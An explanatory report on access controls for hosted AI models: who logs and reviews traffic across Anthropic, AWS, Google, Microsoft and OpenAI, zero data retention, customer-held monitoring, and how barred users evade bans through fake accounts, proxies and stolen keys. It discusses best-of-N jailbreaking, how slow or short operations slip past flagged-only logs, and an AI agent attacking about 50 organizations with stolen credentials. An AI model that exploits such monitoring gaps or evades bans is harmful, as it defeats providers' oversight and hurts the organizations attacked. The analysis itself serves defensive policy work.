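# Evidence and Controls for Deciding Who Gets Access to AI Capabilities Through Cloud and API Services

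## Who controls access to a hosted AI model, and what they need to know

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. Some customers use a chat app, while others connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers never hold a copy of the model, and every request passes through the company's machines, so the company can decline to answer it. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the parameters and run the model without asking permission.

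Deciding when to use that power has become harder as the models have improved. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, Anthropic warns that people could misuse the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons, so the company blocks or limits the model's answers in those fields. But security teams and biologists need the same abilities for ordinary work, and Anthropic invites them to apply for looser limits. Somebody has to tell these customers apart from the dangerous ones, and often no single company has all the information that would help.

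### From developer to end user

A request to a hosted model can involve up to four parties. The model developer trains the model and sets its usage policy. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, offers models from several developers to its own customers. The third party is either a reseller, which passes access on to other companies, or a company that builds a product on the model, such as a coding tool. The fourth is the person who types the request. Many requests involve only two or three of these parties. "Provider" here means whoever serves the model to the customer, which can be the developer or the cloud platform.

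Who runs a hosted model can depend on where the customer buys access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.1, a model from August 2026, as available in Anthropic's own apps, on its own API platform, and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can buy it in two ways, which Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* compares. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer logs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model. Foundry resembles the second arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft handles login and billing, while Anthropic operates the service and runs the Fable models only on its own infrastructure.

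| | Direct from Anthropic | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Processes prompts and answers | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Checks the login | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | Microsoft |
| Sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | Microsoft |
| Manages rate limits | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft |

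### What each party can see

When a customer buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic receives their contact details, payment, prompts and the model's answers. When they buy through Amazon Bedrock, AWS receives all of this instead. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS by default keeps all Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read what the checks flag, but AWS shares none of the retained content with Anthropic, according to the same document. Anthropic therefore writes the usage policy for traffic it cannot read, and AWS has to judge that traffic against Anthropic's rules as well as its own.

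Claude Platform on AWS splits the information differently. AWS handles billing and identity data, and Anthropic handles the prompts and answers. Anthropic also asks each new customer for an owner's email address, the organization's name and type, its country and its intended use. The customer can enter any text in most of those fields.

Anthropic's terms allow it to review some customer content that AWS does not currently share with it. Under the *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts and answers when its models are hosted on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, except for "Covered Models", its label for models that cross certain capability thresholds. Users of Fable 5.1, which is a Covered Model, agree that Anthropic may retain and review what they send. But according to AWS's *Data retention*, an old account setting that permits sharing with developers now has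 no such effect, because Bedrock does not currently share content with them.

Who can read the prompts can vary between models on the same cloud platform. In Microsoft's Foundry catalog, Microsoft acts as the data processor for models it hosts and sells by the request, while Anthropic is the processor for Claude.

Resellers and products can make it harder for Anthropic to see who is using its models. If a coding tool sends requests for ten thousand programmers under one API key, the tool's maker knows who its customers are, but Anthropic may see a single, very busy account. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a partial remedy, in which the business in the middle can register each of its end customers and attach an identifier to the requests it makes for them. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* shows that a profile can mark the customer as either the user of a product or a company buying resold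 access. The profile can also include a country, an account status, a sign-up date, and a hash of the email address (a scrambled version that allows matching without revealing the address). A careful reseller can make its customers much more visible this way, but Anthropic does not verify the details, so a dishonest reseller can invent customers.

### What each party can do

The developer has the widest set of controls, and some remain in place when a cloud platform offers the model. AWS notes that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, comes to Bedrock with blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. These are smaller automated systems that score requests or answers and can stop them. Developers can also impose conditions on the cloud platform. Anthropic, for example, cannot read Bedrock traffic, but it can require that someone else be able to. Some developers require AWS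 to carry out human review as a condition of offering their models, and Bedrock returns an error if a customer calls such a model from an account whose settings forbid that review.

Other controls depend on the route. One is fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's own API can do this within a single call if the customer turns the feature on. Foundry lacks this feature, so the customer has to set up the retry. Rate limits cap how much a customer can use in a given time. AWS manages them on Bedrock, and Anthropic manages them on Claude Platform on AWS.

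A model developer can also verify people who use its model through another company's product. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for relaxed blocks. Anthropic says that someone who uses Claude inside another company's product needs an enrollment link from that product's maker, and that only some products support the program. A legitimate user can therefore miss out because of a decision by the product's maker.

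Both kinds of provider can stop a customer's access. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a suspected violator, slow down or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. AWS can email the account holder to ask what they are using Bedrock for. If the customer breaks the terms or fails to reply, AWS can suspend access to one model or to the whole service.

The least selective measure is to withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in mid-2026 in an episode involving a US export control directive. Anthropic restored it to customers on its own services before those on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry.

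A reseller or product company can cut off its own customers and choose which model answers when a classifier blocks a request. End users have little leverage beyond rewording the request, applying for verification, appealing, or going elsewhere.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

A dual-use request is one whose wording and answer could serve either defense or attack. Questions about malware persistence are an example. Persistence is whatever lets malicious software survive a restart, such as a scheduled task or an entry in the list of programs that start when someone logs in.

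Suppose two people paste the same malware into an AI model and ask, in the same words, how it persists. One works in incident response, which means finding, analyzing and stopping attacks on an organization's own systems. She has to find every foothold before she reconnects the machines, because the intruder may return after the next reboot if she misses one. The other has obtained a rival gang's tool and wants to copy the technique. The correct answer, including the file paths, is the same for both.

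A classifier that receives only the text has to give both requests the same score. Making it more accurate at reading text does not help, and neither does moving the threshold at which it blocks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point precisely:

odds of an attacker, given the text = odds of an attacker beforehand × (chance that an attacker writes this text ÷ chance that a responder does)

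If attackers and responders are equally likely to write those words, the fraction in brackets is one, and the provider learns nothing about the sender from the request. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 people who ask this question is an attacker. Blocking the question then turns away 499 other people for each attacker it stops, while answering it helps all 500.

Real requests contain some clues about the user's purpose, but the easiest clues to use are also the easiest to fake. An attacker can simply write "I work in incident response." Better evidence comes from outside the single request, such as who the person is, whether anyone has verified that, what the account did last week, and what it asks next. The responder will probably ask how to remove the malware, while the thief may ask how to make it harder to find. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for keeping records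 of its Covered Models, since some kinds of misuse can only be detected across many requests.

Some cybersecurity requests are less evenly balanced between legitimate and harmful use. Anthropic writes that "All security capabilities are dual use", but still sorts them by that balance. Among the activities that its filters block on its Opus and Sonnet models, it separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Prohibited uses have little or no legitimate defensive application, so the provider can decide most cases from the text of the request. For high-risk dual uses, it also needs to know who is asking.

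### Refusals, blocks and bans

Model refusals, classifier blocks and account bans come from different systems and call for different remedies, though users tend to call all of them "being refused". A model refuses a request because of how the developer trained it. A classifier is a separate system that stops the request or cuts off the answer partway, whatever the model would have written. A ban applies to the whole account, so it shuts out harmless requests along with harmful ones.

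Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier are easy to confuse, even in the technical records, because Anthropic marks both with the same stop reason, "refusal". When a classifier was responsible, a second field names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anyone who counts refusals from the first field alone will mix the two and will not know which one to fix. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request also returns a normal, successful response, so a search for failed requests will not find it.

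A block is also weak evidence against the person who triggers it. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its usage policy, and that benign security work can trigger the "cyber" category. It bans accounts for other reasons, which it lists as repeated policy violations, opening an account from an unsupported location, breaching the terms of service and being under 18. People who think their ban was a mistake can submit an appeal form.

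### The four outcomes of a decision

Any of these measures counts as a denial if the user does not get the capability they asked for. This includes falling back to a weaker model, although its answer may be good enough for the job. Combining the decision with the nature of the request gives four possible outcomes.

| | Legitimate and allowed by policy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Served | Right grant | Missed abuse |
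| Denied | False denial | Right denial |

If the provider answers both people who asked about persistence, it correctly grants one request but misses one case of abuse. Blocking both correctly denies the abusive request but wrongly denies the legitimate one, so a rule based on text alone can only replace one error with the other.

The provider's logs record whether it served a request, but not whether the request was harmful, which someone has to establish separately. The provider may learn of a false denial because the responder complains, but an attacker who gets a useful answer has good reason not to report it.

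Whether a denial counts as a false positive depends on the policy. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, to discourage people from probing its safeguards in bulk, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic also advises professional biologists against using the Fable models, because its safeguards divert a large fraction of dual-use questions on subjects such as virology and drug design. The likeliest explanation is that a diverted question about drug design doesn't count as a false positive if Anthropic intended its policy to cover it. Drug designers can therefore go without answers even when the false-positive rate is low, because a low rate can mean that the classifier closely follows a very broad policy.

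### Six measures

A provider can reduce both errors at once only with evidence from beyond the individual request. Six measures supply most of that evidence, but different companies along the chain hold the data for them.

1. Logging coverage is the share of traffic whose content someone keeps long enough, and can review freely enough, to find abuse in it; it informs the choice between answering first and investigating later, and blocking at the outset.
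2. Account evasion is the use of false, borrowed, resold or stolen accounts and keys to get or regain access, and its frequency helps a provider decide whether a ban will hold without an identity check.
3. Abuse concentration describes how unevenly abuse, or the harm from it, falls across accounts or the people behind them, which bears on whether to pursue a few accounts or tighten the rules for everyone.
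4. Denial accuracy is the share of denials that stopped a request the policy really does forbid, and it guides how strict to make a classifier and whether to block a flagged request or fall back.
5. The incident-response refusal rate is how often people dealing with an attack on their own systems meet a denial, and it informs the decision to give them a separate, verified route.
6. Substitution is a user's move to another model or service after a denial, and its extent helps a provider judge whether denying a capability prevents harm or mostly sends the user to someone else.

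## How much traffic providers log and can review

Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small changes to a prompt and needs only one to work. Any single version may look harmless, so the provider needs to compare it with the others from the same account. It can do this only if it has kept the earlier requests. Logging coverage measures how much of its traffic a provider has kept in a usable form.

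### What a coverage figure measures

How much traffic a provider can review depends first on what it stores, which may be all traffic, only traffic that a classifier has flagged, or nothing. The storage period also matters. If records are deleted after four weeks, an investigator who starts looking in week six will find nothing from week one. Access rules matter too, because some providers keep text that only software may scan. Finally, someone has to be able to link records across accounts and platforms, or nobody will see that activity on five accounts comes from the same attacker.

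Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after it has served the request. The name is a little stronger than the practice. Under what Anthropic's *API and data retention* now calls "Legacy ZDR", the company can still keep conversations that its automated systems flag, for up to two years. Some features also fall outside the arrangement. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that it processes later, for 29 days, and it keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. One customer can therefore have both logged and unlogged traffic, so coverage is a share of requests and not of customers:

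coverage = requests whose content someone can still review ÷ all requests

The rules for logging and reviewing traffic differ so much between models and sales channels that each combination needs its own figure. Anthropic, AWS and OpenAI describe their rules but don't give traffic volumes, so outsiders can't calculate how much traffic providers log and can review overall.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, and 600 go straight to the developer, which keeps them for 30 days. Another 250 go through a cloud platform, which keeps them on its own systems, and the last 150 come from customers whose traffic nobody keeps. Between them, the developer and the platform can review 85 percent of the requests, but the developer can review only 60 percent, and nobody can search the full 85 percent at once. If the developer finds a suspicious account among its 600 requests, it can't check whether the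 same person also appears among the platform's 250.

Even full logs of a single account can be hard to use, because Anthropic lets its API customers choose whether to send identifiers that would distinguish one end user's requests from another's.

### How the rules changed during 2026

Until June, business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could use new Claude models without giving it up. In April, AWS still described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers.

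Anthropic changed this on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for both models on every platform, including for customers who already had ZDR. Those customers had to turn on retention in at least one workspace, a subdivision of their account, but could keep ZDR in the others. Users of Anthropic's consumer apps saw no change, because the company already kept their conversations.

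By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Bedrock customers faced a larger change. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, the new models ran only under a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent prompts and answers out of AWS to Anthropic. Prompts to earlier models had stayed inside AWS, and that guarantee had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal reviews. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the advisory firm Securosis, argued that without it Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He also objected to the launch because the sharing option went live in the same minute as the models,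 with no advance notice to customers' security teams, and because AWS had put instructions for blocking it company-wide in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared in a different audit log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss them.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of an export control directive, and by July this first rule had changed. According to Anthropic's help page, AWS now held retained Bedrock traffic and Google held retained Google Cloud traffic. AWS replaced the sharing setting with one called "aws_review", under which its own staff do any human review. The new rule did not change what share of Fable traffic on Bedrock is logged, but it moved the right to review that traffic from Anthropic to AWS.

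OpenAI, by contrast, committed on August 19 to keep offering zero data retention to eligible API customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It acknowledged that some risks show up only across several requests and previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, to look for them. The system scans text stored either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, where it is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity but does not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout and a technical paper for September.

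Anthropic softened its own rule on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the monitored traffic in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so arrangements may differ considerably between customers.

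EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR while they waited, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Anthropic limits the offer to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and reserves the right to withdraw it in response to misuse. For customers who accepted, Anthropic went from logging all requests to its most capable public models to logging at most the flagged ones.

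EFS is still not generally available. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23 (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026). The beta runs on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). On Bedrock and on the Claude service that Google runs, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. The temporary ZDR offer on Bedrock ends on December 31, 2026. AWS will then go back to keeping all Fable traffic from customers on that offer for up to 30 days. It plans to let them supply the storage and the keys.

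### What providers keep as of December 2026

The table below gives the resulting rules. Its Bedrock entries come from AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers for European customers. AWS warns that services can vary by region.

| Model and channel | What someone keeps | For how long | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable from Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS or Foundry | All traffic | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic |
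| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud, run by Google | All traffic | 30 days | Google |
| Claude Fable under EFS with customer-held storage | All monitored traffic | A rolling window | The customer |
| Claude Fable from Anthropic under temporary ZDR | Flagged traffic at most | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | None | Nobody |
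| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's API with ZDR | Only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | As long as review and reporting require | OpenAI |

A single Bedrock account can fall under three of these rules at once. AWS keeps everything a customer sends to Fable 5.1, only flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models, and nothing sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Eligible customers can also ask for full ZDR on the OpenAI models. Permitting review in order to use Fable does not change what AWS keeps for the other models, and customers can limit the permission to one project.

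Bedrock's coverage of Fable is nearly complete because an account that does not permit review can't call the model unless it has approval for ZDR. But a customer who objects to logging can send the same prompts to Opus 4.8 and leave no record with AWS. The customer may have no record either, because Bedrock's customer-side logging is off by default.

Google sells Claude in two forms, one where Google handles the data and one where Anthropic handles it under the same rules as on its own API. On Microsoft Foundry, a retention setting covers a whole Azure subscription, Microsoft's unit of billing and access. A company with zero data retention (ZDR) there has to open a second subscription to use Fable under the standard retention rule.

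According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) lets approved customers keep their content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs, but stored conversations, files and batches follow separate rules. ZDR has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the new Private Safety Processing system does not cover them either.

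### A ten-step operation under two logging rules

How much a provider loses by keeping only flagged traffic depends on how many steps of an operation its classifier recognizes. Take an invented operation of ten requests. Each looks ordinary enough that the classifier has only a 5 percent chance of flagging it, independently of the others. The chance that the classifier flags none of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. The chance that at least one request survives in the log is therefore

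1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The binomial formula, which gives the probability of each possible number of flags, fills in the rest.

| Steps that survive in the log | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| One | 31.5% |
| Two | 7.5% |
| Three or more | 1.2% |

If only one step of an operation survives in the log, an investigator has a single request that a classifier rated as slightly unusual. If recognizing the operation takes three steps, the log will contain at least three about 1 percent of the time.

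The classifier flags at least one step in only 40 percent of these ten-request operations, whether or not the provider keeps all traffic. If the provider does keep it, a reviewer can read the rest of the requests in a flagged operation. For the other 60 percent, software can still search for a pattern across the ten requests, and an investigator can search the archive if a victim later reports an attack.

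These numbers hold only if the flags are independent, which they probably aren't in real traffic. A classifier that recognizes one step of an operation may well recognize the next, and if an attacker has learned to fool it, it may miss every step. In the extreme case, the classifier flags every step of 5 percent of operations and no steps of the others. The chance of finding at least one step then drops from 40 percent to 5 percent, while the chance of finding three or more rises from about 1 percent to 5 percent.

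The length of the operation matters even more. With 100 independent steps instead of ten, at least one survives in the log more than 99 percent of the time, and three or more survive about 88 percent of the time. A log of flagged traffic is therefore poor at finding short, careful operations but can work quite well against long ones. Many attacks by AI agents may be long. Pogorelec describes one from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent targeted roughly 50 organizations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

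Full retention can also miss slow attacks. An attacker who takes one step a week never has more than five steps inside a 30-day archive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* criticizes Anthropic for not having disclosed the length of the EFS window, which meant a security team could not work out what an attacker might hide by going slowly. It also points out that Anthropic argued for storing data over "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right one.

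### Why an empty search proves little without logs

Suppose a provider estimates a 10 percent chance that someone is running such a ten-step operation on a given sales channel, then searches its records and finds nothing. How far it should lower that estimate depends on how likely the search was to find the operation if it existed.

If a search of full logs would catch four out of five operations and finds nothing, the estimated chance that an operation exists drops from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the provider keeps only flagged traffic and the search needs three of the operation's steps to remain in the logs, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 9.9 percent. With no logs, the search finds nothing whether or not the operation exists, so the estimate stays at 10 percent. A true statement such as "we have found no abuse among our ZDR customers" can therefore provide almost no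 evidence that abuse is absent.

The same problem affects comparisons between channels. If a developer finds thirty cases of abuse on its own API and none among ZDR customers, the whole difference could come from logging. Abuse may be less common among ZDR customers, since they have to request the arrangement and many are large, regulated companies. But Anthropic reports attempted misuse involving credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and someone who steals a key also gets any logging exemption attached to it.

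Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen requests that aren't logged under zero data retention (ZDR), as they do other requests, and may well stop someone who asks outright for ransomware. They are weakest against operations whose individual steps look ordinary, and Anthropic introduced retention largely to find such operations.

### Objections to retention

According to Anthropic, many of the companies that resisted 30-day retention saw the security value of keeping the data but found it difficult to use a model that required it, especially in regulated industries. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Rules also restrict who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

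InfoQ reports that Bedrock's first rule required companies in Europe to revise data processing agreements and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the models. American healthcare companies need a contract called a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient records, and their existing agreement with AWS did not necessarily cover Anthropic. Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad.

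AWS decided to keep the data in its own hands, which removed much of the paperwork because its Bedrock customers already had contracts with AWS. This did less to address concerns about the CLOUD Act, because AWS is an American company too.

Attackers can steal any archive of logs, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, as part of *The New York Times*' copyright suit. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data. The article also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which independently tests models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Fable 5 because it did not want data retention to expose those questions.

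Anthropic predicted some of this resistance in its August risk report, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. It expected customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) to dislike the rule, and thought it could lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one. OpenAI's announcement that month suggests the worry was reasonable.

### How far customer-held logs answer the objections

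EFS deals best with the objection about who reads the text. When the system flags a conversation, it creates an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team looks up the conversation in its own storage and, according to Abdullahi, reports back to Anthropic. If the customer is a bank, for example, its reviewers already have permission to read the bank's documents, so nobody new has to see them.

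These reviewers also have information that Anthropic's reviewers would lack. If a customer's employee asks Claude to exploit a vulnerability in a payment server, the customer can check whether she works on the testing team and whether it had scheduled a test that week. The customer may therefore be the better judge of dual-use requests, where the text alone can't establish whether the use is legitimate. It also has a strong reason to act if it learns from the flag that a thief is using its key.

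Putting the logs under the customer's keys and access rules only partly meets the custody objection, because the logs still exist. Under ordinary ZDR, there would be little or nothing for a court to demand or an attacker to steal. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether a party suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers. It adds that both companies' monitoring software has to decrypt text to scan it, so a promise that employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. As of September, neither company had explained this part of its design in detail or published an independent audit.

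Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but a customer that stores the data pays its cloud provider for storage and transfers, and has to staff the alert queue. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service also rejects new jobs, and its hosted agent service does not run.

The largest loss for abuse detection is that Anthropic's staff can no longer read the conversation behind a flag to decide what the flag means. A false alarm and a real attack may produce the same kind of alert, and Anthropic learns which it was only from the customer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also does not use the data to train its classifiers. Both limits make the system's mistakes harder for Anthropic to find and correct.

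A customer's staff can also see only their own company's part of an operation. If someone steals keys from four companies and spreads an attack across them, each security team may find a few odd requests and close the case, while an analyst with all four sets of logs would recognize a single campaign. Automated monitoring could in principle make that connection. Anthropic describes retention as a way to correlate activity "across time and accounts", but does not specify in its announcement whether EFS compares the traffic of different customers. On Bedrock and Google's own service, where the cloud company runs the monitoring inside its environment, any such comparison would presumably be limited to traffic on that company's cloud.

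A conflict of interest also arises when the customer is the suspect. A dishonest executive, a compromised security team or a front company would be reviewing the evidence against itself. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organizations, which should make this rare, and it could still cut off a customer it distrusts. OpenAI's design gives the developer slightly more information, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. But OpenAI can't check the text either unless the customer chooses to share it. Without the text, a developer can't distinguish a customer that has honestly cleared a false alarm from one that is covering up an attack.

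## How barred users return through other accounts

People who have been banned, or whom the provider never accepted as customers, may still get in by opening a new account, renting access from a middleman or using a stolen key. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When new accounts are that easy to get, banning one does little by itself, and the provider has to work out who is behind it.

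### Four routes to another account

The most direct way back is to sign up again under a false name. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes one pool of nearly 5,000 such accounts. Their operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households.

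Barred users can also go through a proxy service, which forwards their requests through its own accounts, so they never need an account with the developer. In a September 2026 joint advisory on the copying of American AI models, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that Chinese AI companies rely on a gray market of these services, known as "transfer stations". The agencies added that some companies switch automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks the one they are using.

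A proxy account can look like a single customer. While reviewing biology traffic, Anthropic found an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers had spent about an hour on the grant application.

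Some people abuse schemes that make access easier or cheaper for particular groups. Anthropic names educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations as the sign-up paths that fraudsters exploited most, and it has tightened verification for all three. Tighter verification can make it harder for students and new companies to get access, because they often have little paperwork. NSA, CISA and FBI describe a related abuse of ordinary plans, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

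The last route is to steal a real customer's API key, the string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. Anyone who holds the key can send requests as that customer, who gets the bill. Because the key belongs to an established account, checks on new sign-ups don't apply.

Many evaders combine these routes. A proxy service may use false accounts, stolen cards and stolen keys at the same time, and its customers may not know which of these their requests rely on.

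### The copying campaigns of 2026

The largest cases of account evasion that Anthropic has described involve distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude, in breach of its terms.

Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. The three campaigns together averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could probably reach in normal work. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

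The labs bought their access from proxy services, which spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account in a network, a new account replaced it.

In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says the activity took place between April 22 and June 5.

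By September, Anthropic attributed a much larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, the pool of nearly 5,000 described above, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company.

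The June and September counts are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic had found all of Alibaba's exchanges up to June 5, at least 122 million more must have followed in the next eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day, or nearly three-quarters of the peak rate. Alibaba may have sustained that rate. Or Anthropic may have later linked older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June, in which case the first count was far too low. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the answer would show how much a provider overlooks even when it is investigating a known actor.

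The campaigns also differed widely in how heavily they used each account. The last column below divides Anthropic's figures evenly across accounts and days, although real traffic would not be spread evenly.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
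| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

A limit on daily requests might have slowed Alibaba at its peak, or Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. It would not have slowed Moonshot, whose accounts each sent about six requests a day. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop most ordinary customers.

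Moonshot's traffic was also unusual because much of it came from people who were not evading anything. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did something similar. A reviewer who opened one of these accounts could find an innocent coding question from an engineer who had never tried to use Claude.

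Account bans can't prevent every form of copying. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained partly on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up the service to collect users' conversations.

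Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the copying and cites it as an argument for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't inspect the request metadata behind its attributions. But other companies have reported similar activity. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI also blamed Chinese firms for large-scale distillation of its models. The joint advisory names most of the same companies, but it gets at least one date wrong. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was released until August 2025 or later. The broad pattern seems well supported, though the exact counts warrant more caution.

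### Stolen keys

Anthropic's September report also describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys while breaking into their software suppliers. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, and compromised a French retail chain. The provider's records would have shown this activity under the name of a legitimate business.

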